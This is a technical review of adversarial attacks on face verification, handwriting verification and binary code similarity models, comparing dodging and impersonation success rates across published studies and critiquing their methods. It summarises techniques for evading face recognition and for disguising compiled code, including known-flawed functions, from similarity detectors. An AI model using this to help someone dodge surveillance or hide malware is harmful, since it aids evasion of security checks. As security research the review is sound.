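Zheng and colleagues describe impersonation as generally the harder goal, but in their measurements it is harder at high thresholds and easier at low ones.

### RobFR: both goals on the same 15 models

RobFR, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests both goals on 15 undefended face models, nine defended ones and two commercial services. On LFW, it uses the 3,000 same-person pairs for dodging and the 3,000 different-person pairs for impersonation. To succeed at dodging, the altered photograph must not match a different photograph of the same person, as in a real system that stores an older picture. For each pair, the benchmark finds the smallest change that succeeds, and it reports the median across pairs.

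The table shows seven of the models under the strongest full-access attack, an adaptation of Carlini and Wagner's method. Changes are root-mean-square values in brightness levels out of 255. Each threshold is the one that gave the model its best accuracy, converted to a cosine.

| Model | Threshold τ | Median change for dodging | Median change for impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-IR | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
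| FaceNet | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| SphereFace | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Softmax-IR | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| ArcFace | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| CosFace-IR | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Dodging and impersonation each needed a change of less than one brightness level on every undefended model. Impersonation needed 13% more change than dodging on FaceNet, but 9% to 37% less on the other 14 models. On all 15 models, the same goal needed more change when three other attack methods were used.

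Much of this pattern corresponds to differences in the threshold. On the four models with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.45, impersonation took 0.89 to 1.13 times as much change as dodging. On the ten models with thresholds below 0.3, it took 0.63 to 0.83 times as much. AM-IR is the exception, with the highest threshold and one of the lowest ratios. Strangers may already have fairly similar embeddings on that model, which would raise its best threshold without increasing the change needed for impersonation.

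Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that impersonation is harder than dodging, and their transfer experiments fit that conclusion better. They computed altered photographs on four open models with a budget of 8 and submitted them to the commercial services. On Microsoft's service, 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts succeeded. Fewer attempts succeeded on Tencent's service, but it did not block them reliably.

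The two orderings are compatible because impersonation depends more than dodging does on the direction of the perturbation. An attacker with full access to the model can compute the right direction, but a direction computed on another model is partly wrong.

The model's architecture affected robustness more than its training loss did. Lightweight networks were easily fooled by alterations computed on other models, and alterations transferred well between similar architectures. Those computed on FaceNet transferred worst. High accuracy gave little protection, since models with over 99% accuracy still failed after changes of less than one brightness level.

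### Preprocessing and robust training

RobFR includes three defences that process each photograph before it reaches the model: JPEG compression, a reduction in the number of brightness levels, and random resizing and padding. It also includes six adversarially trained models. The table uses the same attack and units as before.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Median change for dodging | Median change for impersonation |
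|---|---|---|---|
| None (range over 15 models) | 98.2 to 99.7 | 0.54 to 0.85 | 0.39 to 0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4 | 1.86 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial training, standard | 91.3 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
| Adversarial training, SphereFace loss | 88.9 | 1.43 | 1.93 |

With JPEG compression, the change required for each goal stays within the range for undefended models. Compression appeared to help much more against a weaker gradient attack, where the median change for dodging was 1.36, so testing with only that attack would have overstated its value. With random resizing, each goal requires more than twice as much change as on any undefended model, and accuracy drops only slightly.

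Impersonation required a larger change to the input than dodging did when random resizing was used and on all six adversarially trained models, whereas the opposite was true on most undefended models. The adversarially trained models' lower accuracy may partly explain their result. A model that already rejects many genuine pairs probably scores others just above its threshold, where a small change is enough to dodge.

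Attack success also depends on whether the alteration comes before or after the face is cropped. In RobFR, the experimenters found, straightened and cropped each face before the attack, so the attacker altered exactly what the model would receive. An attacker who alters a whole photograph does so before these steps, which more than halved dodging success in 2026 experiments by Parlayıcı and colleagues. RobFR's small median changes therefore apply only to the model, and a complete system may be harder to attack.

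### Unseen models

Khedr, Xiong and He (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, compared targeted and untargeted attacks with full access to the model and under transfer. They attacked photographs of 5,000 celebrities, with 5,000 other people as targets, and set each model's threshold at a 0.1% false-match rate. Their own method uses an image generator to alter the facial attributes that most affect the model's output, such as hair colour or glasses, rather than adding a faint pattern of pixel changes.

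They computed alterations on FaceNet or ArcFace and tested them on nine other models. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last two columns are averages over the nine other models.

| Surrogate and attack | Impersonation, full access | Dodging, full access | Impersonation, unseen models | Dodging, unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, single gradient step | 97.7 | 94.6 | 12 | 24 |
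| FaceNet, projected gradient descent | 99.5 | 100.0 | 22 | 48 |
| FaceNet, simulated face mask | 95.4 | 100.0 | 13 | 50 |
| FaceNet, facial attributes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 43 | 60 |
| ArcFace, projected gradient descent | 99.9 | 99.9 | 44 | 61 |
| ArcFace, simulated face mask | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16 | 63 |
| ArcFace, facial attributes | 99.7 | 100.0 | 58 | 76 |

With full access to the model, attacks succeed so often at both goals that the success rates don't show whether one is harder. On unseen models, dodging was clearly easier, with the higher success rate in 214 of the 216 combinations of attack, surrogate and victim. Impersonation had a slightly higher rate only for ArcFace alterations of two attributes at once, tested on one closely related model.

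The gap is widest for the simulated face mask, probably because a mask hides features that the model needs to recognise the wearer. This helps the wearer avoid recognition by any model, but it doesn't make the wearer resemble a particular target.

The dodging test was also stricter than RobFR's. Khedr and colleagues compared each altered photograph with its own unaltered original, so the similarity started at 1. A different photograph of the same person would have given a lower starting similarity, which would have made dodging easier and probably widened the gap.

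Two rows of the published results need caution. For the single-step attack from ArcFace, the dodging rate exceeds the impersonation rate by exactly 21.3 points on seven of the nine unseen models. For the basic iterative attack from ArcFace, the difference is exactly 21.9 points on six of them. Separate measurements would almost never produce the same difference so often. The table above omits both rows, and the remaining rows show the same order.

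The attribute attack has no pixel budget, so its lead over projected gradient descent is limited evidence that it is the better attack. Its highest impersonation success rate, 80.5%, was against a model with an architecture similar to the ArcFace surrogate's. Against ResNet-101, the same alterations succeeded only 27.6% of the time.

### Impersonation without dodging

These comparisons use separate alterations for each goal, but an attacker who wants to pass as someone else often wants to avoid recognition as well. Zhou and colleagues tested whether photographs altered for impersonation also achieved this second goal. On unseen models, most of the photographs that matched the target still matched the person originally pictured.

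The experiments used 200 search steps and a perturbation budget of 10, with seven attack methods, three surrogate models and two photograph collections. Across all combinations, impersonation attacks dodged recognition on unseen models between 0% and 18.2% of the time. On the surrogate, most methods dodged recognition more than 90% of the time. The lowest rate was 48.5%, for a method that shuffles and rotates parts of the image during the search to improve transfer.

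In one set of results, with MobileFace as the surrogate, impersonation succeeded on average 25.6% of the time on two unseen models, IR152 and FaceNet. The same alterations dodged 2.2% of the time on IR152 and 18.2% on FaceNet, an average of 10.2%. Even if every photograph that dodged had also impersonated its target, only 40% of the successful impersonations would have dodged, so at least 60% must have matched both the target and the original person.

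This is direct evidence that a targeted success does not always include an untargeted one. At the thresholds that face systems use, the match regions of two people can overlap. Zhou and colleagues also found unaltered photographs that matched two identities. They attribute the difference between full access and transfer to where the boundaries of these regions lie. On the surrogate, the search can move the embedding into the target's region and out of the owner's. The boundaries lie elsewhere on another model, so the same photograph may only just enter the target's region and still be inside the owner's.

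As in the attribute study, the dodging objective compares the altered photograph with the original. If a system instead stores an older photograph of the person, the similarity would be lower even before the attack, so more of these impersonations might also dodge in practice.

### A combined objective and its trade-off

The obvious remedy is to search for both goals at once. With d² for squared distance between embeddings, Zhou and colleagues minimise

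loss = λ × d²(altered, target) − d²(altered, original)

where λ sets the weight of impersonation. A larger λ favours a match with the target, and a smaller one favours escape from the owner.

Impersonation and dodging need not conflict in the embedding space. Suppose the two people's embeddings are perpendicular and λ is 6, a value used in the experiments. If the attacked image's embedding could move anywhere on the sphere, the best point would have a cosine of 0.99 with the target and −0.16 with the original, which satisfies both goals at any ordinary threshold. The goals conflict because the budget limits how far the embedding can move, and only part of that movement carries over to another model. Changes that favour dodging can then undo changes that helped impersonation.

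Zhou and colleagues found that most of an alteration's effect comes from the pixels it changes most. Their method, Adv-Pruning, keeps the changes that matter most for impersonation, resets the least-changed pixel values to their originals, and reuses those values in a second search that favours dodging. The table gives success rates in percent for alterations computed on MobileFace. Dispersion amplification, in the last two rows, is an earlier method for attacking several objectives at once.

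| Method | Dodging, IR152 | Dodging, FaceNet | Impersonation, average on unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation only | 2.2 | 18.2 | 25.6 |
| Combined objective | 3.9 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| Combined, after removing the smallest 20% of changes | 3.4 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| Combined, after removing a random 20% of changes | 0.6 | 4.4 | 15.1 |
| Adv-Pruning with 20% removed | 5.4 | 32.5 | 26.3 |
| Dispersion amplification | 11.0 | 35.6 | 37.4 |
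| Dispersion amplification with Adv-Pruning | 17.5 | 44.9 | 37.8 |

Adv-Pruning raises the success rate of dodging without lowering that of impersonation, but even the best version dodges IR152 less than a fifth of the time. Removing too many changes weakens the attack, because impersonation depends on some of them. The improvement also held when the photographs were JPEG-compressed and when the models were adversarially trained.

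The table gives a separate rate for each goal, so it does not show how many photographs achieved both, which is the figure that matters to an attacker who needs both. For dispersion amplification with Adv-Pruning, dodging averages 31.2% and impersonation 37.8%, but the two sets of successful photographs might overlap heavily or only slightly.

### Stickers on real faces

In a physical attack, the attacker changes their own appearance before a camera photographs them. Printing, lighting, distance and head movement all alter the pattern before it reaches the model. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured how much these changes weaken attacks toward each goal, using FaceAdv, an attack that relies on printed stickers. Ten student volunteers acted as attackers, and three people drawn at random from LFW were the impersonation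 targets. The attackers had full access to three systems.

| System | Dodging, digital | Dodging, physical | Impersonation, digital | Impersonation, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.0% | 75.0% | 63.2% | 4.2% |
| CosFace | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.7% | 29.2% |
| FaceNet | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 54.2% |

Between the digital and physical tests, the success rate fell by at most 9 points for dodging and by 40 to 60 points for impersonation, the targeted goal. An earlier attack with patterned glasses frames had digital impersonation rates of 15% to 71%, which fell to zero on all three systems in physical tests. It still dodged recognition 50% to 62.5% of the time.

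Each of these systems combined a face model with a classifier that assigned every photograph to one of about 150 known people, so they were not verification systems in the strict sense. Any wrong name counted as a dodge, so every successful impersonation was also a successful dodge. This makes dodging more likely to outperform impersonation than it would be under a match threshold.

The sample is also effectively smaller than the 3,300 video frames per system that Shen and colleagues describe for physical impersonation, because frames from one short video are not independent. The three physical impersonation rates equal 1, 7 and 13 successes out of 24, which suggests that Shen and colleagues counted attacker–target pairs instead of frames. If so, only one pair succeeded against ArcFace.

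Impersonation success also varied more with the conditions. On FaceNet, it fell from 54.2% when the head faced forwards to 16.7% when it was turned to one side or raised, while dodging success stayed between 87.5% and 100%. On ArcFace, turning the head the other way raised impersonation success from 4.2% to 29.2%, because it exposed more of the stickers to the camera. Dodging on ArcFace was less stable over distance, falling from 87.5% at 30 centimetres to 37.5% at 70.

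Physical impersonation attacks weaken further when the attacker lacks access to the victim model. Zheng and colleagues designed forehead stickers using an ArcFace model, and the stickers raised similarity to the target by 0.21 on that model. The same stickers raised it by only 0.08 to 0.12 on three other models.

### Projected light

A trial with projected light had much higher impersonation rates. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes projecting computed patterns onto volunteers' faces in a room with fixed lighting. The study involved 50 people and used a strict threshold, set at a false-match rate of 0.01%. The attackers had full access to FaceNet and SphereFace. They attacked a commercial system with patterns computed on FaceNet.

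| Goal | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate the actor Rowan Atkinson | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonate Taylor Swift, Michael Phelps or Albert Einstein | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not tested |
| Impersonate one of the five most similar people in LFW | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | not tested |
| Dodging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

On the commercial system, impersonation succeeded in 60% of attempts and dodging in 70%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 41% to 77% for impersonation and 40% to 89% for dodging, so there were too few attempts to tell which goal was harder.

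Choosing similar-looking targets gave no visible advantage. Attackers matched the people in LFW most similar to themselves slightly less often than they matched Rowan Atkinson, although the two sets of attempts involved different volunteers.

Part of the contrast with FaceAdv comes from how success was counted. Each volunteer moved naturally for about 30 seconds, and an impersonation succeeded if any captured image passed the threshold. This resembles attacking a phone or door that allows repeated tries rather than one that locks after a few failures. The projector also needed calibration to the room, and strong ambient light could overpower the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues ran no matching digital test, so it is unknown how much effectiveness the attack lost in the physical world.

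### Altering both inputs of a pair

Every face attack described so far changes one photograph and leaves the reference unchanged. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 attack on handwriting verification changes both inputs. They call it a relational geometry attack because it tries to reverse the whole pattern of similarities, moving matching pairs apart and non-matching pairs closer together.

The main model attacked is the ballot-mark system described earlier, which judges whether the same person made two marks. Its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 38.6% in a test on 394 pairs, with pixel changes of at most 16 levels. The attack affected same-person and different-person pairs differently, as the average similarities in the table show. The published scores are cosines divided by 0.07, and the table converts them back to cosines.

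| Pairs | Average cosine before attack | Average cosine after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.70 | −0.17 |
| Non-matching | 0.04 | 0.23 |

Matching pairs moved apart by 0.87, more than four times as far as non-matching pairs moved together. Non-matching pairs ended up more similar on average than matching ones. However, the average non-matching pair remained below the system's threshold, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.39.

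The accuracy figure gives a rough minimum for false acceptances. About half of the pairs were matching, so rejecting all of them would have reduced accuracy only to 50%. For accuracy to fall to 38.6%, the system must also have accepted at least 23% of the non-matching pairs. Two of three signature-verification systems fell from 100% and 97% to almost exactly 50%. If half of their test pairs were also matching, they would have reached that figure by rejecting every matching pair and accepting no non-matching ones. The third fell from 98.2% to 32.4%, so it probably accepted many non-matching pairs.

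The attack does not fit the usual definition of impersonation. Its generator alters each image without access to the other one in the pair, so it cannot target a chosen person's handwriting and can only make different people's handwriting more alike in general. The attacker also has to control both the new sample and the stored reference, which is unusual in practice. Zhao and colleagues did not test pairs with only one altered image.

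The comparison with other attacks is hard to interpret. An iterative attack with full access reduced accuracy only to 66.0%, even though it could tailor its changes to each pair. A well-tuned version should come closer to the generator's result, so the gap may be partly due to how the experimenters set up the iterative attack.

Randomly transforming the images before comparison weakened the attack but did not stop it. Accuracy under attack rose from 36.3% to 48.0%, while accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 95.4% to 93.9%. The transformations reduced the movement of matching pairs by 41% and of non-matching pairs by 32%.

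## Query-based experiments on code similarity models

A compiler translates programmers' source code into machine instructions. Two compilers, or one compiler with two optimisation settings, can produce very different instructions from the same source code. A code similarity model scores how likely it is that two compiled functions (self-contained pieces of a program) come from the same source code. Security analysts use these models to find known flaws in products whose source code they cannot see, recognise parts of known malware and detect copied software.

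Three of these models represent code in different ways. Gemini, a 2017 model unrelated to Google's models of the same name, represents a function as a graph of the paths that execution can take. It records eight features for each block of instructions and turns the graph into an embedding. SAFE processes the instructions in order, as a language model processes words, and also produces an embedding. Graph Matching Network (GMN) compares two graphs part by part, so its representation of a function depends on the other function in the pair.

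### Edits that must leave working code

Two requirements limit the use of gradients against code similarity models. An attacker must add or remove whole instructions, whereas a pixel can be brightened by a small amount, and the altered function must still run and do the same thing as before. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the inverse feature mapping problem. A gradient shows how to change the numbers that a model extracts from a function, but there may be no working function with those numbers. For example, Gemini counts the arithmetic instructions in each block, and its gradient might indicate 2.4 more in one block and three fewer in another. An attacker can add two instructions that have no effect, but cannot remove three that the function needs.

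An attacker with query access can edit valid functions directly, without having to convert numbers back into code, and use the model's score to check whether each edit helped. Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues tested two such searches, both limited to inserting instructions that never run. The simpler one is a greedy search, which scores many single insertions, usually keeps the one that improves the similarity most, and repeats. x86-64 processors accept 3,684 instruction variants, too many to try at every step, so this search uses a fixed list.

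The paper's own method, Spatial Greedy, updates the list after each step. It adds some random instructions and some neighbours of the instructions that have just worked best. It finds these neighbours with a separate embedding model, which places instructions with similar uses close together. At the largest setting, the search can score 8,000 versions of a function for each instruction it inserts, and it inserts up to 60. A system that limits or monitors queries would therefore be much harder to attack this way.

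Spatial Greedy improved on the greedy search by only about two percentage points on average, both for targeted attacks on random targets and for untargeted attacks. On Gemini and GMN, however, the greedy search had an advantage because it used information about which instructions each model distinguishes.

### Both goals on three models

Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 500 source functions and targeted attacks on two sets of 500 source–target pairs. They paired functions at random in the first set, with an average length difference of 135 instructions, and chose functions of similar length for the second, with an average difference of five. They also tested a gradient-guided attack with full access to the model, which rounds its result to the nearest valid code. The table gives success rates in percent.

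| Model | Targeted, best of all attacks and target sets | Targeted, Spatial Greedy on random targets | Untargeted, best of all attacks | Untargeted, Spatial Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 36.60 | 27.54 | 53.89 | 53.89 |
| GMN | 59.68 | 59.68 | 93.81 | 91.62 |
| SAFE | 83.43 | 60.68 | 90.62 | 90.62 |

The paper's introduction gives the best success rates, while its comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks uses Spatial Greedy on random targets. The best rate for Gemini comes from the gradient-guided attack on targets of similar length, and the best rate for SAFE comes from Spatial Greedy on the same set. On SAFE, using targets of similar length reduces the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks from 30 points to 7. On the other two models, it lowers Spatial Greedy's success rate by 6 to 8 points.

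The structure of the target also mattered. Most successful targeted attacks involved pairs whose graphs already had a similar number of blocks. Insertion can make a small function resemble a larger one, but it cannot shrink a large function, so some targets probably can't be matched however long the search runs. Pixel changes don't have this limit.

Targeted attacks also needed more edits than untargeted ones. With up to 60 inserted instructions, Spatial Greedy matched random targets on Gemini, GMN and SAFE in 28%, 60% and 61% of cases. The untargeted attack had similar success rates of 23%, 66% and 56% with at most 15 insertions. In a smaller test on 63 functions from the Mirai malware, successful targeted attacks inserted about 30 instructions on average, and successful untargeted attacks inserted about five.

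### Two thresholds of unequal strictness

A targeted attack in these experiments succeeds if the altered function's similarity to the target reaches 0.80. An untargeted attack succeeds if the altered function's similarity to its original falls to 0.50. Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues chose these thresholds after measuring average scores of 0.79 for matching pairs and 0.37 for non-matching pairs. The targeted threshold is more than one standard deviation above the non-matching average, and the untargeted threshold is more than one standard deviation below the matching average.

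Under that rule, the targeted goal is stricter than the untargeted one. To reach 0.80, a function has to resemble its target slightly more than a typical true match does, whereas a function that falls to 0.50 can still resemble its original more than a typical unrelated function does. For the untargeted goal to be equally strict, the score would have to fall to about 0.36.

The starting points partly offset this. An untargeted attack compares the function with an identical copy, so it starts at a similarity of 1 and has to lower the score by 0.50. A targeted attack on a typical unrelated pair has to raise it by 0.43. A score of 0.65 counts as a failure for either goal, although a real system with a single threshold would treat it as a match or a non-match. The success rates therefore show that both attacks work, but the difference between the attacks can't be measured as precisely as these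 rates imply.

### What the demand for valid code costs each goal

The gradient-guided attack often did worse than the query-only searches, which is surprising because it has full access to the model. To find out why, Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues ran it again without requiring the result to correspond to real code. Success rates rose to 86.0–99.8% for targeted attacks and 97.0–100% for untargeted ones. The gradients were therefore informative, and most of the shortfall came from converting the results back to code. The table gives the best success rates, in percent, with the requirement in place.

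| Model | Targeted, valid code | Untargeted, valid code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 36.6 | 39.5 |
| GMN | 55.9 | 84.6 |
| SAFE | 27.4 | 88.4 |

With the requirement, the targeted attack lost at least 59 points on SAFE, and the untargeted attack lost at most 12. On GMN, the targeted attack lost at least 30 points and the untargeted attack at most 16. On Gemini, both attacks lost roughly 50 points or more.

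This experiment is the most direct evidence that discrete edits help to cause the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks. Rounding a computed change to the nearest real instruction shifts its direction somewhat, which matters more for targeted attacks. The experiment does not show that the two goals would be equally hard without discrete edits, since success rates close to 100% hide differences in difficulty.

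A later experiment by an overlapping team supports the same explanation. *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of edit on three models, both together and one at a time. Inserting short pieces of code alone succeeded in 96.2% of untargeted attacks, compared with 95.8% for all four kinds together. In targeted attacks, insertion alone succeeded 37.4% of the time, compared with 52.8% for all four. Reordering instructions alone had some effect in untargeted attacks (17.4%) but succeeded in 7.6% of targeted ones, about what chance would give. Targeted attacks thus benefit from a larger choice of edits, while one effective kind is enough for an untargeted attack.

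### The fall from 97.04% to 45.4%

*Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) motivates its work on targeted attacks by citing a drop in success rate from 97.04% for untargeted attacks to 45.4% for targeted ones. It attributes both figures to Capozzi, Tang and colleagues, who tested eight models with a greedy search. They report separate results for two collection sizes, and the cited figures match the averages of those results.

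The test is a search task. The attacker alters a function, and the model ranks a pool of stored functions by similarity to it. The pool contains four versions of every function, from two compilers with two optimisation settings each. The targeted attacker tries to move the four versions of a chosen function into the top ten, and the untargeted attacker tries to push the four versions of the original function out of it. Each version that ends up where the attacker wants it counts as a quarter of a success, so the published rates include partial successes.

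The table adds a comparison with chance. If the model ranked the pool at random, each version would be in the top ten with probability 10/128 or 10/512. All figures are percentages.

| Pool size | Untargeted attack | Untargeted, random ranking | Targeted attack | Targeted, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 95.8 | 92.2 | 57.1 | 7.8 |
| 512 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 33.8 | 2.0 |
| Average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 45.4 | 4.9 |

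The untargeted attack does only slightly better than randomly shuffling the ranking would. The targeted attack does 7 times as well as chance in the small pool and 17 times as well in the large one. Much of the difference between 97% and 45% therefore comes from the test, because almost every place in the ranking counts as an untargeted success and very few count as a targeted one.

A larger pool makes it easier for an untargeted attack to push a function out of the top ten and harder for a targeted attack to get one in, because more stored functions compete for those places. With a pool of 1,000, the targeted rate fell to 25.3%. If the study had used only the smaller pool, the cited fall would have been from 96% to 57%.

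The baseline scores also differ. Compiler settings change code so much that some versions of a function miss the top ten without any attack. Unaltered functions would score about 14% on the untargeted measure in the small pool and 26% in the large one. On the targeted measure, they would score 7% in the small pool and 1.5% in the large one.

Targeted success rates varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. With 128 functions in the pool, the targeted attack succeeded 89.0% of the time and the untargeted attack 93.8% on BinFinder, which uses a list of code features. On Zeek, which compares short chains of related instructions, the rates were 26.1% and 95.2%, although the attacker used the same search and the same kinds of edit. The untargeted attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on all eight models.

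These attacks also had no limit on the size of the change. The source functions had about 100 instructions on average, and successful untargeted attacks added about 250. Capozzi, Tang and colleagues argue that size matters less for code than for images, as long as the result looks plausible to a person who inspects it. When they penalised extra instructions in a test on three models, both rates fell:

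| Penalty for added instructions | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 52.8 |
| Light | 77.4 | 27.7 |
| Heavy | 24.6 | 9.9 |

The light penalty cut the targeted rate almost in half but reduced the untargeted rate by only a fifth. Under the heavy penalty, targeted attacks did little better than unaltered functions.

### Aiming at several versions of one function

A targeted attacker who wants all four versions of a function in the results needs an objective that covers them together. Capozzi, Tang and colleagues maximise the similarity to whichever version is currently least similar, and the explainer-guided attack does the same. With f for the altered function, t₁ to tₘ for the targets and s for similarity, the attacker looks for the f with the largest value of

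min( s(f, t₁), s(f, t₂), …, s(f, tₘ) )

Suppose the four similarities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, so the objective, their minimum, is 0.4. Raising the first three to 0.95 does not improve it, but raising the last to 0.5 does, even if the first falls to 0.6. Using the minimum prevents the search from concentrating on the easiest version, but it wastes effort if the attacker needs only one match.

One altered input has to approach several points at once, as in the image-ranking experiments with several queries. Versions of the same function should be closer together than random queries, but they still differ considerably. The functions sampled in the explainer-guided study averaged from 411 to 775 instructions, depending on the compiler and its settings. In the earlier study, the attack brought at least one of the four versions into the top ten of the small pool in 74.4% of cases, and all four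 in 39.9%.

### Using explanations to narrow the search

The earlier attack found where an edit would matter most by removing each instruction in turn and measuring how much the score changed. The explainer-guided attack uses an explainer, a tool that estimates how much each feature of an input contributes to a model's output. For SAFE and jTrans, which both read code as a sequence, the explainer is LIME. It makes many slightly changed copies of the input, observes their scores and fits a linear formula to them. The important features are those with large weights in the formula. For Gemini and GMN, the attack uses a similar explainer designed for graphs.

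The attack uses these weights to rank instructions and mostly edits the top-ranked ones. It then recomputes the explanation for the version of the target that is now least similar. The attacker must know which features the model extracts and roughly what type of network it is, so the attack requires partial knowledge as well as query access.

The evaluation uses 100 source functions and counts a success when target versions reach the top five of the pool. These are the success rates in percent for a pool of 128:

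| Model | At least one version: unaltered | At least one: earlier attack | At least one: explainer-guided | All four: earlier attack | All four: explainer-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41 | 78 | 81 | 13 | 15 |
| jTrans | 49 | 82 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 53 | 63 | 67 | 2 | 4 |
| GMN | 65 | 70 | 79 | 0 | 1 |

On SAFE, the new attack raises the success rate by 40 points over unaltered functions but by only 3 points over the earlier attack. Most of the effect therefore comes from attacking at all, and little of it from the explanations. On jTrans and GMN, the gain over the earlier attack is 9 points. (The paper's discussion gives the earlier rate on jTrans as 78%, which would make the gain 13 points, but its table of results gives 82%.)

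The 100 functions in the sample are 25 functions in four versions each, so a single function could account for a gain of 3 or 4 points. In the larger pool, the explainer-guided attack again led on SAFE, jTrans and Gemini, by 4 to 10 points, and fell one point behind on GMN.

Even unaltered functions succeed 41% to 65% of the time, whereas random rankings would place at least one of the four target versions in the top five about 15% of the time. This is probably because the experimenters chose complex functions as sources and targets but filled the pool at random. Long functions probably resemble one another more than they resemble a typical function in the pool. In that respect, these targets were easier than random ones, although the attack had to alter much longer functions than in the earlier study.

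When all four versions have to match, the attacks rarely succeed. The highest success rate is 15%, on SAFE, and no attack on jTrans succeeded. With a pool of 512, the explainer-guided attack succeeded 2% of the time on Gemini and never on the other three models. The condition is very strict, because versions of the target must take four of the five places. Still, the results show that a high success rate for one version does not mean the altered function is similar to all versions of the target.

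Using explanations to choose instructions saved more time on that step than on the attack as a whole. On Gemini, it cut the selection time from 451 seconds to 33, but the complete attack time only from 3,887 seconds to 3,519. On SAFE, the total time barely changed.

Two case studies on jTrans report similarity scores instead of ranks. In the first, the attacker altered functions with known flaws from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to make them resemble harmless ones. Their average similarity to the target rose from 0.869 to 0.917, compared with 0.876 for the average function in the pool. The altered functions were therefore closer to the target, on average, than other functions in the pool, but this does not show that any of them would have ranked near the top of a search.

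### Imitating a target without queries

Kelpie, the attack by Sauger and colleagues, alters a source function so that its structure and mix of instructions resemble those of a target function, while its behaviour stays the same. It does this by comparing the two functions, without using the victim model. The attacker assumes that any model will give similar embeddings to functions that look alike in these respects.

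Sauger and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | Matches the target? | Matches the original? | Average share over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | Yes | No | 40% |
| Confusion | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Evasion | No | No | 20% |
| Failure | No | Yes | 9% |

Only mimicry meets the two-part condition for success described earlier. Its success rate ranged from 32% to 74% on seven of the eight models and was 25% on HermesSim, which represents how data moves through a function as well as the function's structure. Sauger and colleagues write that adding evasion brings the total above 50%. This is true of the average, but not of three models in their detailed results, Trex (47%), HermesSim (49%) and CLAP (exactly 50%).

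Confusion is the same overlap that appeared in face verification, where one photograph matched two people. Because of this overlap, counting the two conditions separately reverses the usual order. When the rows are added, 72% of the altered functions matched the target (the difference from the table is due to rounding), while only 60% stopped matching the original. The target condition had the higher rate on seven of the eight models. However, both figures come from a single attack designed for imitation, and an attack designed only to escape the original would probably do so more often.

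Sauger and colleagues also ran the altered functions through a search of about 1,700 stored functions. Averaging their results over the eight models shows how much the apparent gap depends on the rule:

| Rule | Target matches | Original no longer matches | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decision on each pair | 72% | 60% | 40% |
| Top ten results | 60% | 73% | 42% |
| First result only | 24% | 94% | 24% |

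Every row uses the same kind of altered function. Under the strictest rule, these functions meet the untargeted condition almost four times as often as the targeted one, but under the pairwise rule they meet the targeted condition more often. In the top-ten test, mimicry and evasion together exceeded 50% on all eight models.

The rates count only altered functions that Kelpie could produce. Kelpie requires a target with a more complex structure than the source, so the experiments don't cover targets that are too simple to imitate. Some of the untargeted effect may also come from ordinary sensitivity to compilation settings. When Sauger and colleagues only recompiled functions with a different optimisation setting, the originals dropped out of the top ten about a third of the time.

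### Partial imitation and ordinary obfuscation

To see which part of the imitation mattered, Sauger and colleagues tested the two parts separately. These are again averages over the eight models in the top-ten test:

| What the attack imitates | Target in the top ten | Original out of the top ten | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 18% | 38% | 10% |
| Mix of instructions only | 24% | 53% | 11% |
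| Both | 60% | 73% | 42% |

Either half of the attack alone achieves more than half of the full attack's untargeted effect but only about a quarter of its targeted success. The combined targeted rate is twice the sum of the separate rates. A model that uses both structure and instructions apparently matches code to the target only when both are roughly right, while a mismatch in either can be enough to stop it matching the original. GGSNN, which is built mainly on the graph of execution paths, was the exception, with structure alone achieving 35% mimicry.

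Ordinary obfuscation tools make compiled code hard for people to analyse, but they don't steer it towards a particular target. Sauger and colleagues ran the same functions through one such tool and compared the results with randomly chosen targets. The models often failed to match the altered functions to their originals, but almost none of the altered functions matched a target. This agrees with the geometric argument that random movement can take an embedding out of its own region but almost never into a chosen one.

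The two-part condition is not necessarily easier to meet when the target is similar to the source. Another test used 60 functions with known security flaws as sources and the corrected version of each as its target. Success rates on the eight models were between 24% and 35%, no better than for unrelated targets. When the source and target are nearly alike, an altered function that matches one will often match the other, which counts as confusion.

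### Training models on the imitations

Sauger and colleagues then tried adversarial fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a mixture of normal and altered functions. They used 5,000 altered functions and three models. The figures in the table come from applying the published changes to the original top-ten results.

| Model | Target in the top ten, before and after | Original in the top ten, before and after | Mimicry, before and after |
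|---|---|---|---|
| GMN | 57% → 13% | 40% → 50% | 39% → 5% |
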